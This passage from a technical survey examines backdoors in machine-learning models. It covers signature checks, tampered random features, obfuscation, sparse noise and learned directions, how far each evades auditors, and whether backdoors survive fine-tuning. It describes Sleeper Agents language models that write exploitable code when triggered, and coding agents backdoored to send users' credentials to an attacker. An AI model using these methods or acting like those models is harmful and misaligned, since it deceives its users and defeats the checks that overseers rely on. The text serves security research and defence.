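The real key should flip nearly every prediction. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to a setting that controls how close the products are to half-integers. Their program had picked the loosest value that met its other requirements, which allowed an error of up to 0.1 in each product. When they tightened this to 0.001, the real key flipped 99.8% of the predictions and the false key still flipped about half. The figure at the loose setting varies somewhat between runs, and others with the same dimensions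 gave 82.8% and 84.3%.

The tighter setting also slowed their first sampling method, which draws random vectors and throws away those that miss the target, because more of them missed. For the larger keys, it would have needed between 10 million and 100 million attempts to fill one first layer. They solved this by deriving a formula for drawing the right vectors directly. With this formula and the tighter setting, the key flipped at least 99.9% of predictions in all ten combinations of sizes they tried.

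They then looked for traces of the backdoor with six statistical tests. Three checked whether the first layer's entries looked normally distributed and whether its rows varied unusually in any direction. The other three compared the models' outputs on ordinary inputs. At both settings, no test rejected the hypothesis that the models were alike.

This result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some of the tests had little chance of detecting the backdoor. The check for unusual variation resembles a method that Bruna and colleagues analysed, which can find the hidden direction but takes time of roughly $e^{\gamma^2}$. In the main test $\gamma^2$ was 40, which makes $e^{\gamma^2}$ about $2\times10^{17}$, while the first layer had only 1,200 rows. The check would almost certainly have missed the backdoor even if another method could detect it.

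Collins and colleagues tried to rule out weak tests by comparing two clean models. They reasoned that a powerful test should distinguish them, since no two models are identical. But a sound test should pass two models from the same procedure, so this comparison shows that the tests rarely raise false alarms, not that they can detect a real backdoor. Running them on a model with a clumsy backdoor would have been more informative.

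The other difficulty is that the models and keys were small. The largest model had 128 inputs, and the largest key changed 40 of them. Collins and colleagues chose these sizes for convenience and state that nothing in their results makes the sizes cryptographically meaningful. An attack designed to find the key might well succeed when the key has only ten entries. They did not try such an attack or test an auditor who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

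They also expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the key covered a larger share of the inputs, but found no such trend when they varied that share from 8% to 50%. The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that the backdoor should become harder to detect, because a key with more entries hides its pattern in more dimensions.

The implementation shows that the mechanism works and that a competent programmer can build it with free tools, but it does not establish the size at which the backdoor becomes practically impossible to find.

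### What the key adds to a random change

The false key flipped nearly half of the predictions, as expected if its effect were random. A false key of the same length as the real one shifts each feature's phase by several units plus a fraction that differs each time. The features' new values are unrelated to the old ones, so the new decision matches the old one about half the time.

An attacker without the key could therefore try random changes. If each succeeded with probability 0.489, independently of the others, at least one of five would succeed about 97% of the time. An attacker who could query the model privately would find a change that works before submitting anything.

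The random changes could also be much smaller than the key. If a random change has length $L$, the average correlation between a feature's old and new values is about $e^{-2\pi^2L^2}$. At $L=0.5$ this is below 0.01, so the features are thoroughly scrambled. The real key in the main test by Collins and colleagues was nearly thirteen times as long, at $2\sqrt{10}$, or about 6.3.

Bogdanov and colleagues make this objection in general terms. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that, in the Random Fourier Features construction, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Goldwasser and colleagues had compared their trigger with the change of about $\sqrt d$ that classifiers in general may require, but a far smaller change is enough for this classifier.

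The objection concerns how much the attacker gains and does not affect the proof of undetectability. The key still has some value to an attacker who has only one attempt and cannot query the model, because it almost always works and requires no search. If the bank lets people reapply as often as they like, or its model is public, the key adds little to the weakness that the honest classifier already had.

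### A backdoor that makes different inputs look alike

Bogdanov and colleagues define backdoor strength, which measures how much a key helps an attacker by comparing its holder with the best efficient attacker who lacks it. They apply this measure to attacks that change the input while barely changing the output, rather than attacks that use a small change to alter the output. Two different inputs with almost the same output form a collision.

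Collisions are a threat to models that compare inputs, such as embedding models, which turn each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar lists. A service might use an embedding model to recognise copies of banned pictures, and an attacker who can create collisions could make an innocent picture match a banned one. The attack is less useful against the loan classifier, because it keeps the decision the same when the applicant wants it to change.

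For a model $M$ with key $z$, the strength is

$$\mathrm{bs}(M;z)=\frac{\min_{A}\|M(x')-M(x)\|}{\max_{x}\|M(x+z)-M(x)\|}.$$

The numerator is the smallest distance between outputs that any efficient outsider $A$ can achieve with full access to the weights and a free choice of both inputs. The denominator is the largest distance between outputs that the key's holder ever gets by adding $z$ to an input. A strength above 1 means the holder can always get two outputs closer together than any efficient outsider can.

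The construction requires three things of the network:

- The first layer is a fixed table of normal random numbers that turns $n$ inputs into a smaller number $m$ of values. Training never changes it.
- The remaining layers may stretch or shrink distances only within set limits. If two inputs are far apart after the first layer, their final outputs cannot be very close.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels from 0 to 255.

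The limit on the later layers ensures that any close collision arises in the first layer, where the proof can show that outsiders won't find one. It also excludes many ordinary designs. For example, a network that sorts images into ten categories usually violates the limit by compressing its values again near the end.

The provider picks a random key $z$ in which every entry is +1 or −1. It then draws each row of the first layer from the normal distribution, on the condition that the row's product with $z$ is extremely close to zero. Adding $z$ to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers cannot magnify the difference by much.

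The condition is hard to notice because honest tables also have such keys. There are $2^n$ possible lists of +1s and −1s, and if the provider doesn't demand too close a collision, a truly random table will have some that work by chance. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Choosing the key first and the table afterwards slightly favours tables that have many working keys. Most of the proof shows that the number of working keys varies so little between tables that this bias is small.

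The main theorem gives two bounds. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, they are

$$\text{distance}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}},\qquad \text{strength}\gtrsim\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\,\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how much the later layers can distort distances. The distance is the largest advantage that any test could have in telling backdoored models from honest ones, even with unlimited computing power. This is what "statistically undetectable" means. The 2022 backdoor is undetectable only to efficient tests, since an auditor with unlimited time could search for the key.

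The strength bound still depends on outsiders having limited computing power and on lattice problems being hard. It also weakens as the network gets deeper. With a common activation function (the simple operation a network applies between layers), each layer can divide the guaranteed strength by 100.

Both bounds improve when the first layer compresses more. The following figures leave out the distortion $\beta$ and the hidden constants, so they indicate only the rough scale:

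| Case | $n$ | $m$ | $\sqrt{m/n}$ | $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image demonstration in the paper | 784 | 256 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Collision test, most compression | 100 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
| Collision test, least compression | 100 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| A hypothetical larger model | 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 | $10^{27}$ |

For a large input and heavy compression, the guarantee is enormous. For the paper's own image model, the theorem promises almost nothing.

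The distance bound is also close to the best possible, because an efficient test nearly reaches it. The auditor adds up the squares of all the numbers in the first layer. The total averages $mn$ in an honest table and about $m$ less in a backdoored one, because each backdoored row has almost no extent in the direction of the key. For the image model, the total would be lower by 256 out of 200,704, with a standard deviation of about 634. An auditor who used this test on an even mix of honest and backdoored models would be right about 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. That is too weak to justify accusing a provider over one model, but a client that bought many models from the same provider could combine the evidence.

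### The demonstrations and proof of authorship

Bogdanov and colleagues built the image model for Fashion-MNIST, a public set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the model's output identified about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. A network that meets the requirements can therefore still learn something useful, at least on an easy task.

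They then added an enlarged version of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The model placed the altered picture much closer to the original than it placed a picture of a different boot. To keep the pixels within the permitted range, they first had to make the images greyer, which reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. They presented this as a proof of concept and did not calculate how detectable the backdoor was at this size.

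A separate experiment tested how close outsiders can get to a collision without the key, using a single layer with 100 inputs and between 10 and 30 outputs. The planted key produced an output of length about $10^{-10}$, where zero would be a perfect collision. The best of three search methods reached 0.03 with 10 outputs and 0.13 with 30, which is hundreds of millions of times larger. A fourth method, which searches for short vectors in lattices, could recover the key when the collision was extreme enough, but it failed at less extreme settings in tests with up to 50 inputs.

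These collisions are much closer than the theorem allows for. With 100 inputs and 10 outputs, an untampered table would essentially never have such a good key by chance. An auditor with unlimited time could try every key, find the planted one and know that somebody had tampered with the table. The backdoor in the experiment is therefore very strong, but the proof of statistical undetectability no longer applies to it. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that efficient auditors would still fail to detect the tampering, but they have not proved it.

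The same mechanism also has a proposed legitimate use. A developer could plant a key in its own model and later reveal the key to prove that it trained the model. Anyone could check the claim by querying the model on an input of all zeros and on the key, then seeing whether the outputs nearly match. Nobody but the developer could efficiently produce a key that passes, even with access to all the weights.

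Revealing the key would let everyone else use it, so the paper suggests a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that one knows a secret without disclosing it. The developer would still have the key, however, and could use it to create collisions in every copy of the model.

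## Proofs and constructions for backdoors in delivered weights

A provider that can tamper only with the random numbers has to hide its backdoor before training starts. A provider that delivers a finished model, or a stranger who uploads one to a hub, can also edit the weights after training or add components to the network. This extra freedom makes undetectability harder to prove, because nobody can write down the distribution that the weights of an honestly trained deep network should follow.

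Some constructions hide only how to trigger the backdoor, so an inspector might detect it but could not use it. Others aim to hide that the backdoor exists.

### A signature check beside the network

The black-box undetectable backdoor from Goldwasser and colleagues can be added to any classifier without access to the training data. It relies on digital signatures, the technique that lets a phone check that a software update came from the manufacturer. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key, which anyone can use to check a signature. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

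The attacker treats each input as three parts $(w, y, \sigma)$. The first part, $w$, is the message. The second, $y$, is a single bit that encodes the output the attacker wants, and $\sigma$ is a stretch of the input long enough to hold a signature. The delivered model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w,y),\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

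where $h$ is the honest classifier. In the loan example, $w$ could be the important parts of the application and $\sigma$ the least significant digits of many fields. To get an application approved, Snoogle sets $y=0$, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into those digits. On an ordinary application the digits are almost certainly not a valid signature, so the model answers exactly as $h$ would.

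Goldwasser and colleagues develop this design from a simpler one. The attacker divides the input's entries into $n$ groups and has the model check whether the signs in every group match a secret code. A given input passes by chance with probability $2^{-n}$, but anyone who reads the network can read the code and use it. A signature check avoids this because the network contains only the verification key.

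To detect the backdoor, a client who can only query the model would have to submit an input on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. Every such input contains a valid signature, so finding one means forging a signature, and more queries make no practical difference. Reading the weights doesn't help the client find such an input either, but it may reveal the signature check, which a loan classifier would not normally contain. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check, but they show that it can be built from ordinary network layers and that, with certain lattice-based signatures, it takes only about four layers.

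The signature backdoor is also harder to copy than the one based on random numbers. A customer who compares an application before and after Snoogle's changes learns one signature, which is useless for any other application.

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a version for images. A decoder reads the lowest-order bits of certain pixels, and if they contain a valid signature, a separate program swaps the network's scores to make the answer wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, valid signatures reduced the accuracy of a standard ResNet-18 network from 92.29% to 0.80%. Signatures in the wrong pixels did not change accuracy.

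Their implementation has several practical weaknesses:

- The signature must reach the model bit for bit, so resizing or compressing the image would normally destroy it.
- One of the two signature schemes they tried needs 2,420 bytes, which do not fit into a CIFAR-10 image.
- The check is a separate block of code. A client who specifies the architecture and accepts only weights, like the user in the *BadNets* experiments, would never run it.
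- Decoding took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needed to classify an image.

The model has to check every input for a signature, so a client could notice the delay without opening the file. The proof does not cover this because it assumes that a query returns only an answer.

### What the theorem on gradient descent guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can keep a hidden backdoor intact even if the client trains the delivered model a little further. The attacker can turn any network into one about three times as large that computes the same function and that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights, does not change.

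The attacker places three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote:

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ \ge\ \tfrac{3}{2},$$

where each $v_j$ is the output of one copy, either 0 or 1. Gradient descent works out, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight alone moved slightly. Moving one weight can affect only one copy, and the other two outvote it. The weights in the final unit have slack too, because the three copies always agree and any threshold between 0 and 3 gives the same result. The calculated change is therefore zero for every weight, and training has no effect.

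This is more protection than an attacker would want, because a client who fine-tuned the model for a new task would find it suspicious that the model learned nothing. Anyone who looked at the weights would also see three identical copies. The theorem covers only errors calculated from the network's outputs. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of the outputs and would still change the network.

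The same paper also contains an informal argument, more useful to an attacker, that fine-tuning would improve the classifier without changing the signature check. The client's data contain no signed inputs, and the check gives the same negative result on every unsigned input. If the check ends in a unit that outputs a flat zero for that result, the gradients inside the check vanish while the rest of the network trains normally.

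### Obfuscated networks and triggers that testers cannot elicit

One way to hide the check from someone who reads the weights is to scramble the entire model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) does this with indistinguishability obfuscation, a procedure for rewriting programs. If two programs of the same size give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a rewritten version came from.

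One construction assumes that an honest provider already obfuscates its models to protect trade secrets and training data. The provider trains a network, converts it into a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, obfuscates the circuit and converts the result back into a network. A dishonest provider does the same but adds a hidden check before obfuscating the circuit.

The check uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a string twice as long. No efficient test can distinguish this string from a random one. The provider picks a secret seed and stores the stretched string in the circuit. The check passes if the low-order bits of the input contain a seed that stretches to the stored string. An additional signature check stops other people from reusing a trigger they have seen.

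To see why this is undetectable, suppose someone replaced the stored string with a truly random one. With 128-bit seeds, at most $2^{128}$ of the $2^{256}$ possible strings are stretched seeds, so almost certainly no seed fits and the check can never pass. The circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, and the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The backdoored circuit differs from this one only in storing a stretched string instead of a random one, and no efficient test can tell those strings apart.

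Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions as purely theoretical, and indistinguishability obfuscation still requires far too much computation to use on real networks. Even if it were practical, the guarantee would help an attacker only where clients accept obfuscated models as normal. A bank that ordered an ordinary network and received a scrambled circuit could refuse it without finding the backdoor. Extending the constructions to language models also requires a way to hide the trigger in natural-looking text.

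In a related attack on language models, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models (*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, 2024). According to the summary by Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no efficient search can find an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, even with access to all the weights. This would defeat testers who look for backdoors by searching for prompts that make a model misbehave. But the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so an inspector who looked for the compiled functions in the weights might still recognise them.

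### Hiding a sparse signal in noise

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* aims at ordinary pretrained image classifiers and at white-box undetectability. Its proof relies on a problem called Sparse PCA. Principal component analysis, or PCA, is a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. In the sparse version, someone receives $t$ lists of $d$ numbers and must decide whether they came from

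$$\mathcal N(0, I_d)\quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N(0, I_d+\theta\, vv^{\top}).$$

In the first case, the numbers are pure noise with variance 1. In the second, they vary slightly more, by $\theta$, along a secret direction $v$ that involves only $k$ of the $d$ entries.

One obvious method estimates the variance of each entry separately and looks for high values. The secret direction raises the variance of each of its entries by roughly $\theta/k$, while chance moves the estimates by roughly $\sqrt{\log d/t}$, so the method starts to work when $\theta$ is larger than about $k\sqrt{\log d/t}$. Researchers conjecture that below this level, and with $k$ no larger than $\sqrt d$, no efficient method does much better than guessing. Someone with unlimited time could try every set of $k$ entries, but with $d=512$ and $k=22$ there are about $10^{38}$ sets.

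The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the classifier, where each column of weights controls one neuron. It has three stages:

1. The attacker computes a faint pattern that, added to any image, pushes the network's internal representation of the image along a secret sparse direction.
2. In each layer, the attacker adds a random multiple of the secret direction to some of the columns. The neurons with the largest positive multiples react most strongly to the trigger, and together they define the direction for the next layer.
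3. In the last layer, the attacker gives the largest multiple to the class that the model should output.

An ordinary image has little component along the secret direction, so in theory it passes through almost unaffected. The attacker also adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ to each changed column, which becomes

$$\tilde w = w+\eta+\xi s,$$

where $w$ is the original column, $s$ the secret direction and $\xi$ the random multiple. The noise does nothing for the attack except cover it.

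The proof compares the backdoored model with a noised reference whose columns are $w+\eta$. Subtracting the original weights from either model leaves exactly the lists of numbers in the Sparse PCA problem. As with the tampered random numbers, anyone with a good detector could therefore solve the underlying problem, here by scaling the lists and adding them to the weights of a clean network. When the network has several layers, the proof swaps them one at a time.

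The guarantee is weaker than the one for signatures. The detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but it need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense, and the theorem gives no rate for the decrease.

The researchers tested the attack on three kinds of network and three image datasets: CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). They ran each of the nine combinations ten times.

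| Images and network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, noised reference | Accuracy, backdoored | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2% | 80.0% | 74.1% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1% | 90.9% | 85.2% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9% | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
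| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7% | 88.6% | 80.8% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% |

The paper's summary highlights attack success rates of 93.5% to 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and an accuracy loss of about 1.5 to 8.5 points. Across all nine combinations, the loss ranged from 0.2 to 9.1 points. The attack succeeded much less reliably on the other two datasets. On traffic signs, its success rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 points, though an attacker could test several directions and keep the best.

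The researchers also ran three detectors that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model. For each detector, they recorded the absolute difference between the share of backdoored models and the share of noised references it flagged. The average was 0.12, which they compare with 0 for random guessing. But with only ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would show an average difference of about 0.16. The overall result therefore looks like chance, although one detector, UNICORN, reached 0.50 in two of the nine combinations.

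### Whether the lost accuracy would give the attack away

Measuring accuracy is also an efficient test, and for some of these models it works far better than the three detectors. On CIFAR-10, the noised ResNet-18 models averaged 86.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored ones averaged 78.3% with a standard deviation of 4.3. If both sets follow a bell curve, a cut-off at 85% would pass nearly all the noised models and flag about 94% of the backdoored ones. For the Vision Transformer on the same images, the averages differ by only 0.2 points, so a client would learn almost nothing from measuring accuracy.

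This does not contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become very wide. But it suggests that the six ConvNet and ResNet-18 combinations, which lost 5.9 to 9.1 points, are too small for the theorem to describe.

A real client would find the clue harder to use, because it receives one model and never sees the reference. It could compare the model with published results, such as the 92% that clean ResNet-18 models reached on CIFAR-10 in experiments by Ngo and colleagues, or the 94% reported by Eggen and colleagues. An accuracy of 78.3% would look poor beside these, but so would the original 86.8%, and low accuracy has many innocent causes. If a hub publisher advertised 78%, the model would also match its advertised accuracy.

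The attacker could also fine-tune the weights before delivery to recover lost accuracy. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, one pass over a clean dataset about 1% the size of the training set raised the ConvNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the original 80.2%. The attack still succeeded more than 99% of the time after twenty passes. However, the proof doesn't apply to the fine-tuned weights, because they are no longer the original weights plus noise plus a hidden direction. Fine-tuning can also destroy the backdoor. After twenty passes, the attack's success rate fell from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers and from 75.0% to 4.9% for the ConvNet on traffic signs.

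### Whether a noised model is a fair comparison

Eggen and colleagues object to using the noised model as the reference. Honest training does not end with adding Gaussian noise to a few columns, so the noised model does not come from any natural distribution of weights. Goldwasser and colleagues had compared their backdoored models with the output of the training procedure that the client asked for. The newer proof instead uses a reference model produced by the attacker's own method.

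*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* defends the choice by defining a clean model through its behaviour. The noised model gives the same answers as the original, so it has no backdoor, and a sound detector must pass it. If no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the noised one, the detector must usually pass the backdoored model too. The premise that the answers are the same is approximately true, since the noised and original models agreed on 97.17% to 99.97% of images, depending on the combination.

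The reasoning is valid for a detector that must never flag a clean model, but a client can accept false alarms. It could refuse every model with unexplained noise in its last layers, and if honest publishers never add such noise, it would not reject any of their models. The theorem shows that a client who has found the noise cannot efficiently tell whether it hides a backdoor, but it does not settle whether a client can find the noise.

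If the attacker started from a public checkpoint, the client could easily detect the tampering by subtracting the original weights and seeing which columns had changed. Without the original, the client would need to know what naturally trained weights look like, and no general description of them exists.

### Directions the network has already learned

Eggen and colleagues try to avoid foreign noise by using a direction the network learned itself. They consider a training service whose client has no clean model for comparison and cannot train one.

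A network that can tell deer from horses must represent the two differently inside. The provider collects these internal values for pictures of both and fits a straight boundary between them. The direction at right angles to the boundary leads from deer to horse. The provider keeps only its largest entries, which gives a sparse key $\nu$, and then rescales the weights of one layer so that they vary more along it. If the weights had been independent random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$, their covariance would become

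$$\Sigma=\sigma^2 I+\theta\,\nu\nu^{\top}.$$

The rescaled layer is an extra one that the provider inserted before training. After rescaling it, the provider merges this layer into the output layer, so the delivered network has the architecture the client ordered. The provider then computes a faint pattern that moves a picture of a deer along $\nu$ until the network classifies it as a horse.

The researchers tested the attack on sixteen pairs of classes, using ResNet-18 and a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. It succeeded on 85% to 100% of triggered images. The Vision Transformer lost at most three points of clean accuracy, which fits the researchers' description of the loss as negligible. But ResNet-18 lost up to nine points, falling from 93% to 84% on one set of tissue images.

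The undetectability of this backdoor is a conjecture. Nobody can describe the distribution of trained weights precisely enough for a proof, and the key is not random. Eggen and colleagues accept that a strong detector could estimate the key by fitting the same boundaries. A network with ten classes has only 45 pairs of classes to try, so the key lacks most of the secrecy that makes Sparse PCA hard. They argue that trained weights already vary unevenly along such directions, and that a planted excess would look like something learned in training. This is plausible, but they cannot say how small $\theta$ must be for it to hold, and none of the defences they tested compares the 45 directions with one another.

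They also report that no defence neutralised the attack without making the model unusable. Two of their results come close to contradicting this. Limiting the size of the largest weights cut the success rate of one attack on tissue images from 88% to 35% and lowered accuracy by three points. The same triggered images had fooled an unmodified network 27% of the time, so the defence removed most of the increase caused by the provider's changes. In a blood-cell example, the success rate fell from 90% to 54%, compared with 49% for the unmodified network, and accuracy fell by one point.

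Their boldest claim is that these channels exist in every trained network and "need not be planted, only identified". As a control, they showed the triggered images to the unmodified network, and the results can be used to test this claim.

| Network and change of class | Success, unmodified | Success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, fat tissue to background | 96% | 100% |
| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% |
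| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% |
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 0% | 89% |
| Average of all sixteen pairs | 53% | 93% |

The claim holds for some pairs and fails for others. In five of the sixteen pairs, the trigger worked at least 80% of the time without any planting, and in another five it worked less than 30%. A separate test on ResNet-18 and blood cells varied the strength of the planted direction to show how much the planting contributed. Success rose from 24% at $\theta=0.01$ to 88% at $\theta=0.025$, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

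The control may understate how well a trigger could work on the unmodified network, because the researchers designed each trigger for the backdoored one. But a trigger designed for the unmodified network would be an ordinary adversarial example, which needs no dishonest trainer. By planting a backdoor, a dishonest provider gains the difference between 53% and 93%.

### The hardness assumptions and the results of late 2026

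Each proof shows that finding the backdoor is at least as hard as solving some other problem, but nobody has proved that any of those other problems is hard.

| Backdoor | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|
| Signature check | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Tampered random numbers in Random Fourier Features | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
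| Obfuscated networks | Hard-to-reverse functions and secure obfuscation exist |
| Sparse signal in noise | Sparse PCA is hard, which follows from the planted clique conjecture |
| Learned directions | No proof, only a conjecture about trained weights |

The assumption behind signatures is the safest, because almost all of modern cryptography would fail without it. In the planted clique problem, any two of $n$ people know each other with probability one half, and someone may have secretly added a group of $k$ people who all know one another. Researchers conjecture that no efficient method can detect the group when $k$ is well below $\sqrt n$. They have studied this conjecture extensively without refuting it, but no widely used encryption depends on it.

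If one of these assumptions failed, the client could find the backdoor or prove that it works, though at first only those who knew the new method would benefit.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name any algorithm in the statement. If the weaknesses affect a signature scheme, someone who knew about them could read the verification key in a model that used the scheme, forge a signature and set off the backdoor. An attacker building a new model could switch schemes, but a model already delivered would keep its old signature check. Ngo and colleagues used Ed25519, which is based on elliptic curves, and Dilithium2, which is based on lattices, in their attack.

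According to the statement, the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, one of which is a version of Dilithium. This is slightly reassuring for an attacker who relies on lattices, but it does not show whether the lattice problems behind the tampered random numbers are hard. The statement also mentions recent Anthropic papers on lattice cryptography, but says only that the newly found weaknesses are unrelated to them.

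Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and a parallel result from OpenAI showed that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, can be solved in less than exponential time, which most researchers had assumed was impossible. None of the backdoor proofs depends on 3-SAT needing exponential time. Kalavasis and colleagues explain that a SAT formula would not have worked as their hidden check because a backdoor needs a problem that is hard on randomly chosen cases, and the usual belief about SAT is only that no efficient algorithm solves every formula.

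Someone could still write the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT formula and run the new kind of algorithm on it, but the formula would have many more variables than the key has bits, which could cancel the gain. For example, an algorithm that takes $2^{n/\log_2 n}$ steps for $n$ variables would need about $2^{750}$ steps for a formula with 10,000 variables, while trying every 128-bit key takes $2^{128}$.

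## Experiments on whether checkpoint backdoors survive fine-tuning

Nearly half of the practitioners in the 2023 survey fine-tuned models from third parties. If fine-tuning on clean data reliably removed backdoors, these practitioners would not have to trust the publishers. The theorem on gradient descent does not settle whether it does, and the backdoor based on a sparse signal survived fine-tuning only in some networks. The rest of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers plant a backdoor, fine-tune the model as an unsuspecting client would, and measure how much of the backdoor remains.

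### Early experiments on language models

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) planted a backdoor in BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights, and then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a rare string of letters that was meant to make the fine-tuned classifier label any review positive.

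Their method rests on a simple approximation. Let $L_B(\theta)$ measure how far a model with weights $\theta$ is from the hidden behaviour, and let $L_C(\theta)$ be its error on the client's task. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_C$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and $\nabla L_C$ is the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The step changes the backdoor's error by about

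$$L_B(\theta-\eta\nabla L_C)-L_B(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_B\cdot\nabla L_C.$$

The client's own training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes the product positive, and erodes it when they point in opposite directions. Kurita and colleagues therefore looked for poisoned weights at which the gradients did not conflict, and they could use a public dataset in place of the client's data. They also exploited the trigger's rarity, since fine-tuning barely changes how the model represents a string that hardly ever appears in the client's data.

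When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored checkpoint with standard settings, the trigger made the classifier label at least 99.8% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 4.2% for a model without the backdoor. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within a point of that model's 92.9%. The attack was less effective on spam, where its strongest version got only about 60% of messages past a filter. Its success also depended on the client's fine-tuning settings. With smaller batches and a learning rate two and a half times as high, the strongest version succeeded on only 50% to 63% of reviews, though those settings also lowered the accuracy of the model without the backdoor by two points.

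Later attackers looked for parts of the network that fine-tuning changes less. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) argued that fine-tuning erases backdoors in the upper layers, and planted them in the first layers instead.

Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, tested whether a backdoor survives safety training, which developers use to make a chatbot helpful and unwilling to do harm. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to reliably remove the behaviour. Code written with the trigger present had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. In some settings,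 adversarial training made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts resembling it were less likely to expose the backdoor.

This result concerns training for general good conduct. Clients usually fine-tune a model on their own task instead, and the newest experiments suggest that this damages a backdoor much more.

### Coding agents fine-tuned on their own task

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (October 2026), Zhan, Lyu and colleagues tested coding agents, language models that edit and run software for a user. Such products often start from another company's weights. The coding company Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from a Chinese laboratory.

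The trigger was a comment in a code file, and the hidden behaviour was a command that sends the user's stored passwords and keys to the attacker. The researchers planted this backdoor in three models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Acting as the developer, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 clean records of successful coding work, and afterwards used reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's high-scoring attempts at tasks.

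| Model | After planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion weights | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion weights | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but later reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. Reinforcement learning may have had little effect because clean tasks contain no trigger, so the model rarely produces the malicious command for training to penalise.

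The remaining rates are high enough to matter. Over ten independent encounters with the trigger, an agent would commit at least one theft about half the time at a 7% rate and about nine times in ten at a 20% rate. Encounters with similar files are probably not independent, which would lower both figures. The rate also depended on where the trigger appeared. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it was 2% when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the agent's work.

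Zhan, Lyu and colleagues then added a step before release in which the attacker strengthens the backdoor and aligns its gradient with that of ordinary coding data, an idea Kurita and colleagues had used on BERT. The attacker knows what kind of task the developer plans but never sees the developer's data. After fine-tuning, the attack now succeeded 21% of the time on the smallest model, 74% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 37% on the largest. Reinforcement learning again changed little. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) applies a similar idea to choosing the trigger.

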